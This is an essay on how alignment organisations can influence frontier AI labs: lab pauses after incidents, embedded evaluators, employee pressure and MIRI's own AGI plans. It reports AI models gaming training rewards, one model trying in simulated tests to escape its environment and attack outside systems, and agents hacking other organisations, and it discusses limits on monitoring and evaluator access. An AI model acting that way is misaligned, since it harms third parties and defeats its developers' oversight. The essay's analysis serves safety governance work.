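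Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of the month, though some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. On 1 September, the day after the disclosure, Anthropic released two new models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The pause may have delayed the models, but Anthropic didn't say so, and it released them within about a month of the incidents.

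Anthropic also revealed steps it had taken in the spring, before any of these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, after noticing that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because staff were creating them faster than anyone could vet them. The freeze did not stop training. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, and removed those until it had fixed them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

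These steps are weaker evidence that a lab will give something up for safety, because Anthropic had commercial reasons for much of the work. A model that games its rewards is a worse product as well as a riskier one, and the messy code behind the environments needed an overhaul.

The work probably did make the models safer, though. To see what would happen without such checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its environment and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. If this is right, even a few weeks of checking can prevent some dangerous behaviour, provided people use the time to fix the causes.

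### The delay announced in November

Unlike all the others, Anthropic's latest slowdown was not prompted by an incident, at least according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers set in training that a thief would need to copy the model. He wrote that Anthropic had not yet met the standard it wanted for the next generation. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the full passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

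More than 100 technical staff also moved from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic's existing models remained available. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought the transfer made the announcement more than a delay. The transfer may also outlast the delay, since the company could keep people on safety work after the pretraining run begins.

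Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

Labs rarely publish their training schedules, so outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay is real. The run might not otherwise have begun in November, or another problem, such as a shortage of chips, might have held it up anyway. The delay was also still in progress in early December. A January start won't by itself show that Anthropic reached the standard it set, because the company could relax the standard to keep to the date.

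Anthropic may also have had more than one motive for the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation that would slow the whole industry, and presents his company's voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in them. The delay was therefore partly meant to persuade lawmakers and rivals. It was still a real delay, but Anthropic might be less willing to repeat it if nobody else responds.

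Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. With the old pause commitment gone, this is the closest thing Anthropic has to a promise to stop regardless of its rivals, and it depends entirely on what its leaders believe. OpenAI's leaders don't plan to stop either. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that continuing to build smarter AI was "imperative".

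### Google DeepMind's missing record

According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's disclosure of its summer pause made it the second leading lab to reveal one, after OpenAI. Google DeepMind has not publicly disclosed a pause.

Google had delays in 2026, but the reports attribute them to causes other than safety concerns. Nolan's article on the lab's troubles that summer described stalled models, missed deadlines and exhausted staff. Delays caused by poor performance are not evidence that a lab would hold back a model that worked well.

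DeepMind may have held something back without mentioning it. Anthropic's February rollback only became public six months later, in a post prompted by the summer's incidents. DeepMind probably also had reason to consider a pause, since Axios wrote in August that every major lab had reported recent cyber incidents. So there is still no good test of the original claim that DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if given good reasons. The evidence comes from two companies that have different owners and whose chief executives had publicly called for a slowdown by late September.

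### What made the companies slow down

Most of the recorded restrictions and pauses followed incidents. OpenAI's first restrictions came immediately after the Hugging Face attack, its September halt followed an escape, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training after its models misbehaved in tests. In each case the danger was no longer hypothetical. The companies also had a business reason to act, because an AI system that hacks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers.

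OpenAI's written threshold also mattered, although its effect is hard to separate from the Hugging Face attack's. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its announcement listed the attack and Astra's capabilities as separate reasons for urgency. The threshold does seem to have caused the pause on Astra work, since Astra had not been involved in the attack.

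It is harder to tell how much arguments contributed. Some people in the industry credited the lab employees' open letter on pacing with the August pauses. Nolan quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who called the pauses a possible success for the letter and hoped labs would act before an incident next time. But the incidents had prompted the letter too, so the pauses might have happened without it.

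The letter's signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Their leaders acted willingly, but pressure from staff could still have helped. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that the company would have lost even more researchers without a pause.

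The November delay is the best evidence that reasons alone can change a lab's behaviour. But Amodei had been working on AI risks since 2016, so nobody had to convince him in 2026 that they were serious. By his own account, circumstances had changed, with AI advancing faster and the trade-offs becoming more acute. Persuasion may therefore work with a long lag. An alignment organisation that convinces a researcher today might see no result until that researcher runs a company and something goes wrong, and it would have trouble proving it had contributed.

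These cases weigh against the claim that leaders cannot slow their organisations down even when convinced they should. At both companies, the leaders decided to suspend valuable work, and it stopped. But the known halts lasted from days to several weeks, and the longest delay is a planned one of at least six weeks. No company is known to have abandoned a finished model or knowingly let a rival overtake it. Investors and staff who tolerate a short pause might well resist one of six months, and neither company has tried a pause that long.

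Commercial pressure could also give labs a reason both to announce pauses and to keep them short. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan suggests that they were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave.

The public also has to rely on the companies' own accounts for much of this record, including when they stopped, what they stopped and why they thought it was safe to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the August pauses but told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Release dates are among the few things anyone can check, and they show little sign of a long interruption.

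Outsiders have had better access to the incidents than to the pauses. The UK institute discovered one of the incidents itself, but Anthropic then left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the incidents it reported in July. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and extending it requires Anthropic's consent.

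## Engaging with a lab from inside and outside

An alignment organisation that wants to influence a frontier developer can talk privately to its leaders, send people to work on its safety team or give it research to use. It can also test the lab's models, place evaluators inside the company or help employees organise. A lab may welcome some of these and refuse others, and it can use some of them for good publicity without changing what it does.

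### Persuading leaders in private

Around the start of 2023, the alignment researchers Thomas Larsen and John Wentworth discussed whom an outsider should talk to at a lab. Wentworth would start with a decision, such as whether the lab publishes a particular advance, find out which few people really make it, and take them through the reasoning until they saw why they should decide differently. He compared this to selling software to hospitals, where it makes more sense to call whoever buys the software than to advertise in medical magazines. He thought that making random employees more worried about AI might do some good, but not much for the effort.

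Larsen agreed that decision-makers came first, but he didn't know which decisions would matter, and he wanted the whole company to think clearly when those decisions came. He imagined an ordinary OpenAI employee testing a model during training and seeing its intelligence rise rapidly past the human level. The employee stops the run and shows the leadership a graph, OpenAI warns DeepMind, and both companies stop scaling up. Larsen also believed that OpenAI had only about a hundred employees, most of them close to the leaders, so good ideas would spread.

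Wentworth conceded that an outsider could talk to all hundred. But he thought incentives come to dominate people's behaviour as an organisation grows. For example, one team might write safety tests, and other teams might win praise, and perhaps promotions, when their products pass. Those teams would learn to pass the tests whether or not the products are safe, even if everyone has heard about the danger.

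OpenAI soon grew far beyond a hundred people, which supports Wentworth's view. But Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to discard three days of training resembles the start of Larsen's story.

Lab leaders are also difficult to persuade because they have heard the argument before. According to *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on strategy, new arguments work badly on people who already know a subject well. The essay recommends changing how much weight they give to things they already believe, which requires first finding out why each person isn't convinced. It also advises against mentioning superintelligence, but that advice is dated because lab leaders now often talk about it themselves.

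Persuasion can also backfire. Wentworth's example was Elon Musk, one of the first famous people to take the danger seriously. Musk decided that the real problem was too little public access to AGI, and helped found OpenAI to build it openly. Wentworth said many people think the harm from this outweighed the good from all the alignment community's other outreach. A reader called the example cherry-picked and suggested Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as a possible counterexample. But Musk's case still supports Wentworth's advice to argue for a particular decision, because someone who accepts only that AI is dangerous may choose a remedy that makes things worse.

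An organisation that has regular private meetings at a lab also has something to lose by criticising it. MIRI has sometimes challenged labs in public instead. In late 2022 Rob Bensinger relayed a challenge from his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares for Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their alignment plans, as OpenAI had just done. Yudkowsky suspected that neither company had a plan. Some readers thought MIRI should have shown the labs a draft first, since they might have supplied facts it lacked. Bensinger was happy for people to share drafts voluntarily, but worried that requiring it would deter critics who were less sure how the labs would receive them.

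An organisation can tell that private persuasion is working if it names a decision in advance and the lab's leader then gives something up to make that decision. Friendly meetings and public statements of concern are much weaker evidence.

### Joining a safety team

A researcher on a lab's safety team can study unreleased models and talk every day to the people who train them. Alignment researcher Mark Xu started a debate over whether safety researchers do more good at Google DeepMind than elsewhere.

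One commenter had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the cultures of DeepMind and Anthropic. He thought DeepMind could no longer be fixed, because it was too large and complex for a few worried employees to change how it made decisions. He thought Anthropic wasn't good enough either, but that it might become so because enough people there cared. He would reconsider his view of DeepMind if someone inside could explain why its decision-making was fixable, but he recognised that Rohin Shah and his colleague Neel Nanda, the obvious people to ask, probably couldn't say anything convincing in public. Confidentiality is one of the main drawbacks of joining a lab, because it keeps insiders from showing outsiders whether their presence makes a difference.

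The commenter also said that, to convince him, Anthropic would have to explain publicly why the problem is hard and plan to campaign, in some circumstances, for a worldwide shutdown lasting twenty years or more. Amodei has since done some of the explaining, but he opposes a stop, so Anthropic would fail this test.

Another commenter replied that alignment research is useful wherever people do it, as long as they publish it, and that a few more researchers at DeepMind wouldn't make the race worse. This is a good defence of joining to do research, though DeepMind's tighter publication rules have weakened it. It doesn't support joining to change the company's decisions, which Turner tried and failed to do at Google.

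Remmelt Ellen argues that technical safety work at the labs does net harm. He complained to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, about its job board, which listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as handpicked ways to help the world. Some of these posts were in IT support or product engineering. The charity removed one post he had flagged and kept most of the others.

Ellen argues that engineers make other machines safe by first deciding what the machine is for, who will use it and where, whereas AI companies build systems for every purpose and rely on safety researchers to find a fix later. Those researchers can't keep up as the models grow, so their role becomes almost ceremonial. Their presence also makes the company look responsible, which helps it fend off stricter laws and recruit idealistic engineers, who then make the models more powerful.

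A commenter gave several reasons to take even a ceremonial job at a lab. Researchers who have lunch every day with someone worried about AI will probably take the worry more seriously. Safety staff learn what is happening inside the lab, and may be in place when its internal politics change. They can also blow the whistle, which outsiders can't. Ellen said his view depended on this last point. If employees were willing to expose bad practice, their presence might do more good than harm. But he saw few signs that they were willing, and asked when they would start, if not now.

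Some have spoken up since, including Turner, though only after Google had signed the contract he opposed. Ellen's argument is most convincing for jobs unrelated to safety, where an employee adds to the lab's output but gets little say. It is weaker for hands-on safety work. Anthropic's checks on its training environments in 2026 seem to have prevented some dangerous behaviour, and only people inside the company could have carried out those checks. If everyone who worries about AI stays away from the labs, people who worry less will build the same models.

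Someone already on a safety team can judge the team's influence by whether it has ever delayed a release the company wanted, and whether it gets the computing power and staff that leadership promised.

### Supplying research a lab can adopt

Even a working solution of the kind Soares hoped to bring the labs might meet resistance. *Reshaping the AI Industry* describes a hypothetical trick that solves the alignment problem but adds 10% to the computing needed for training, and raises the question of whether the industry would bother to use it.

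The essay proposes offering the industry research that suits its habits. Companies like results they can measure, problems they can divide among teams, and work that makes money. Much alignment research has none of these qualities, but research into the inner workings of models might gain them. The essay cites a rough estimate that for each researcher working on safety, 49 work on other things. At that ratio, if every researcher spent 2% more of their time on alignment, the total time spent on it would roughly double.

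The obvious objection is that this makes the lab's products better, since a model that does what its users want is safer in some ways but also much easier to sell. The essay accepts this and proposes judging research by how much it speeds up capabilities compared with what the same person would otherwise have done. That comparison makes sense for a capabilities researcher who switches to half-useful safety work, but it doesn't excuse an alignment organisation whose staff would otherwise have done no capabilities research.

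Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has worked with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint projects that tested training methods meant to prevent scheming. Other joint work found that as reinforcement learning continues, a model can increasingly favour what its automated grader rewards over what users ask for. Such a finding helps OpenAI improve its product, but it also gives the company and everyone else a specific reason to distrust further training of the same kind.

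A lab that adopts a technique only when it also improves the product shows little concern for safety. Better evidence of concern would be that the lab still uses a method after a year even though it slows training or makes a model slightly worse.

### Testing models from outside

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. The GPT-5 tests covered areas including scheming, hacking and the model's ability to work alone for long periods. The testers get access they couldn't get otherwise, and the company gets expert checks and some credibility.

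METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR sent each company a private report, and the company approved which confidential details could appear in the public version.

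METR names Google DeepMind as a past partner in pilot assessments of frontier risk, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. These companies also give METR free use of their models, though donations pay for its work.

METR has criticised Anthropic in public, even though it depends on the company for access and so has a reason to go easy on it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic kept working with METR after this, which counts in favour of both. By contrast, Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing the month after the institute reported a Claude model's misbehaviour. No public evidence connects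 the two events, but an evaluator without a legal right of access can't rule out a connection.

Tests just before release also miss a lot, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The attack on Hugging Face came from models at an earlier stage of development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A tester who receives only the model can't examine those procedures.

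### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's work. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to admitting such evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

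By 15 October a METR team had started to get this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. The six people on METR's team have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news article based on the announcement. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

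On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the other three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

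| Evaluator and lab | Staff and duration | What they may see | What the lab can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture and similar categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; employees on an approved list | Confidential information; anything learned from employees that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
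| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use; selected alignment tests and past transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about internal-only models |

METR also plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

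OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage employees who might have something worrying to report.

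OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Apollo may be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

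The most informative result so far comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there between August and October and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

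METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. Without access to the private version, outsiders would not have known about this difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

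AP (2026) covered the estimate on the day METR published it, and NPR reported that the findings led to new calls for regulation. Amodei probably learned little from the findings, since in September he had already named the acceleration as his first concern.

Readers had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October. The work had started two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Publishing the methods behind a speed-up could do that, so alignment organisations should take this reason seriously, although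 a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that embedding METR could make oversight worse. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. On this view, the evaluators give the company credibility and make real regulation look less urgent.

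Gyges is right that the bank comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is. METR has said that it doesn't claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. In 2025, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't work against a developer who tried to game them. But the November findings embarrassed Anthropic more than they reassured anyone, so in this case at least, METR wasn't shielding the company from criticism. The evidence might also help legislators who want an evaluator that companies can't dismiss.

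Evaluators can partly make up for having no veto by reporting to someone who has one. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and can also bring disputes about access to the committee. If the committee delays a model because of such a report, the delay will be strong evidence that embedded evaluation works. Until then, the best sign that it works is a published finding that the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

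### Pressure from employees

The lab employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared in July 2026. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than Mowshowitz reported. The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

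The signatories did not ask any company to pause, or the government to slow anything yet. That probably helped them win over senior people, including Amodei and Meta AI's chief scientist. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google. Stephanie Chan, a Google research scientist, added a comment in which she counted Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down.

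John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, explained that a statement like this might work by creating common knowledge, meaning that each signatory knows the others are worried and that the others know it too. A researcher who suspects she is alone in her worry will keep quiet in a meeting, but she may speak up if she has seen her manager's name on the list. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

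The August pauses came soon after the statement, and Amodei borrowed its title for the September essay in which he promised embedded evaluators. By mid-October Anthropic had also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The employees' influence on these events is uncertain. Amodei wrote that the acceleration of AI and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him to slow down, and he didn't list the statement among his reasons.

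A petition that the chief executive signs is more useful for supporting what he may already want to do, against investors or rivals who object, than for putting pressure on him. Staff have had less success when they opposed their employer, as Google's staff did over military contracts. An outside organisation can help by giving employees evidence, legal advice or a safe way to find each other, but if it seems to be running the campaign, managers can dismiss the campaign as outside agitation. The organisation should also think carefully before urging people to resign, since the ones who listen will be those who care most about safety.

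Employee pressure is clearly working if a lab gives up something it wanted because staff objected, and those staff still have their jobs and influence a year later.

### When to end an engagement

An organisation should write down its reasons for leaving before it begins, while it has no access to lose. It could reasonably suspend the work, and say publicly why, if any of these things happens:

- The lab forbids it to disclose the limits on its access. Apollo, METR and Transluce all negotiated the right to say how redactions or other restrictions affected their conclusions, so a lab that refuses this is offering worse terms than its rivals.
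- Access shrinks after an unwelcome finding, or the lab narrows the question until no answer could embarrass it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.
- The lab cites the organisation's involvement as evidence that a model is safe, when the organisation never examined that model or question, and won't correct the claim.
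- The lab becomes a major source of the organisation's income, or offers jobs or shares to the people assessing it. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down, but few small organisations could refuse that kind of money.
- Staff start to soften criticism to protect the relationship. Someone with no contact with the lab should read drafts and ask what the authors took out.
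- People who joined to work on safety spend most of their time on products or capabilities.
- The lab misses a specific promise, such as a share of computing power, and won't set a new date.
- The organisation reports a serious danger to the people with authority to act, they accept the evidence, and the work continues unchanged.

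## Building advanced AI inside an alignment organisation

Even an evaluator on good terms with a lab works there only as long as the lab allows it. An organisation that builds advanced AI itself doesn't need that permission. In the original form of this plan, a small group with better ideas about alignment builds the first advanced system, then uses it to end the danger from careless projects. The second step is essential because other labs would otherwise keep building advanced AI.

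### Friendly AI

MIRI originally planned to build advanced AI itself. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2006, its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki. "Friendly" meant benevolent, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) analysed how designers might build an AI with benevolent goals.

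Around the same time, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky described the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as building a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own design and become the first AI to surpass humans. The institute was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects, so it meant to engage as well as compete. An early planning document, *The Plan to Singularity*, assigned the design of the seed AI to a private research team and suggested that understanding the problem better might reduce the resources needed.

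Yudkowsky came to think that benevolence was much harder to build than he had assumed, and from about 2003 the institute concentrated on that problem. A reader commenting on his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* summed up the revised plan as solving Friendliness before building a powerful AGI, and thought it was risky. One obvious risk is that other projects would go ahead and build AGI without waiting for a solution.

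In October 2013 MIRI discussed its strategy with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He said the work didn't have to happen in "MIRI's basement", but it needed a project far more concerned about safety than any that existed. He had never had much hope of giving some results to a project that was about to destroy the world and making its AI safe that way.

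Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly think about building its own Friendly AI or about producing research that anyone could use. The answer depends largely on how late in development people can make a system safe. Yudkowsky thought a safe design could borrow components from elsewhere, such as a vision system, but that nobody could add safety to a finished system designed without it. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people do, the later they can add the results, and that building safety in from the start takes the least research but much more outreach. Amodei doubted that parts nobody fully understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous.

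Yudkowsky's view implies that an alignment organisation has to build the system or work with its builders from the beginning, while Steinhardt's implies that it can leave the building to others and supply them with methods. The participants also disagreed about how the builders would respond. MIRI's summary of the conversation (2014) records that Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard.

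### MIRI's private research programme

MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that it would explore some new research directions without publishing the results, at least until late that year. It wanted to avoid bringing AGI closer by accident, and to spare its researchers from weighing the dangers of every new result. Its senior staff now expected AGI sooner, which left less time for new labs to appear, so they concluded that the existing labs would matter more. The same update reported a joint research project with DeepMind and plans for closer contact with both DeepMind and OpenAI. So MIRI was cooperating with DeepMind at about the time of the retreat that Taylor remembers.

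MIRI described the programme in general terms in its *2018 Update* (November 2018). MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method for training modern models. It thought that an AGI built with today's methods would be too opaque to align. It wanted a method that was as widely applicable but that people could understand and direct from the outset.

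By then MIRI was keeping most of its research private by default because it couldn't predict whether its insights would be safe to publish. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the rounding errors in a calculation could be. It makes answers more trustworthy without speeding anything up, and MIRI thought an alignment discovery like this would be safe to share and that everyone should have it. Others might resemble probability theory, which isn't enough on its own to sort photographs but was central to the discovery of modern machine learning.

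Secrecy also helped MIRI's researchers think. They reported shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. But MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism from outsiders and show donors that the work deserved their money.

MIRI mostly wasn't trying to compete with DeepMind. It said it wasn't aiming to beat ordinary machine learning on efficiency or speed of development, and that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. It hoped to pass its understanding on to whoever needed it before they built AGI, which fits Soares's memory of wanting to solve alignment first and persuade people second. But a general replacement for gradient descent would also be a way of building powerful AI, which helps explain why Taylor remembered some capabilities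 research counting as alignment research.

The programme was small. MIRI planned to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017, when DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone. By 2020 MIRI's spending had risen to slightly over $7.4 million, and it had expected to have about 20 researchers early that year.

Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. It was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. He didn't know whether to blame its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

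Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since MIRI had so much support that year that it skipped its usual winter fundraiser. Outsiders can't tell whether the theory was wrong or whether another team might have made it work, because most of the research is still private. Publishing the research would at least have helped the next group avoid the same mistakes.

MIRI had also bet against the method the rest of the field was using. At the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky was contrasting older networks with a newer kind he considered less mysterious. By 2018 MIRI knew how successful neural networks were but still chose another approach. A research group can reasonably make such a bet, but it would be much harder for a competitor, which would have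 to make an unproven method catch up with one its rivals were already spending heavily to improve.

### Yudkowsky's conditions for an adequate project

In 2017 Yudkowsky also drafted a list of what any AGI project would need, which MIRI published five years later as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). In the comments, Bensinger quotes a 2017 strategy summary that explains what such a project would be for.

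The summary works backwards from a good future. Humanity needs a time of stability to decide what it wants, which requires ending the period when any new AGI might destroy it. New technology is the most likely way to do this, and AGI that works on a few specific science and engineering tasks is the most likely way to develop that technology in time. MIRI called this a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned AGI with no more ability than those tasks require.

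A project that built advanced AI would need a long enough lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would also need to know what each part of the system was working on and how the parts interacted. MIRI didn't expect most approaches to AGI to produce systems that could be aligned afterwards without a delay of several years. The leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, which would not be enough time.

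The conditions make a useful checklist for anyone asked to fund or join a would-be competitor:

1. **Trustworthy command.** Could the people in charge stop the project if it looked dangerous, and could an investor or supplier overrule them?
2. **Research closure.** Can the project keep its discoveries private, even after the people who made them leave?
3. **Operational security.** Could a rival company or a government steal the code or the model's weights?
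4. **Commitment to the common good.** What would hold the founders to their promises once the system could make them extremely rich or powerful?
5. **Priority for alignment.** How much of the staff and computing power goes to alignment, and do the researchers look for ways their own designs could fail?
6. **Resources.** Does the project have enough money, chips and people to finish, without giving up any of the other conditions to get them?

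MIRI said in 2017 that no existing project met all its conditions, which are hard to meet together. Raising money usually brings in investors who want a say in decisions, and a larger staff means more people who could leave with the secrets.

The fourth condition matters a great deal because the plan ends with a private group using its AI to remove a danger posed by everyone else. The 2017 summary didn't name the technology that would do this. If it involved disabling rivals' systems, governments would probably treat it as an attack, however good the group's intentions.

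Yudkowsky later lost confidence in this last step. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that a handful of coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. By 2022, according to Bensinger, he and Soares knew of no alignment research direction promising enough to focus on. MIRI has since begun campaigning for an international halt, as its chief executive explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

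### What it costs to enter

Developers measure their largest computing sites by the electricity they use. Industry executives estimate that a one-gigawatt site can cost about $50 billion to build, according to Particle.news' *NVIDIA Invests in Thinking Machines, Pledges Gigawatt-Scale Vera Rubin Systems*. That is nearly 7,000 times what MIRI spent in 2020. The largest technology companies each spend more than $50 billion a year on data centres and equipment.

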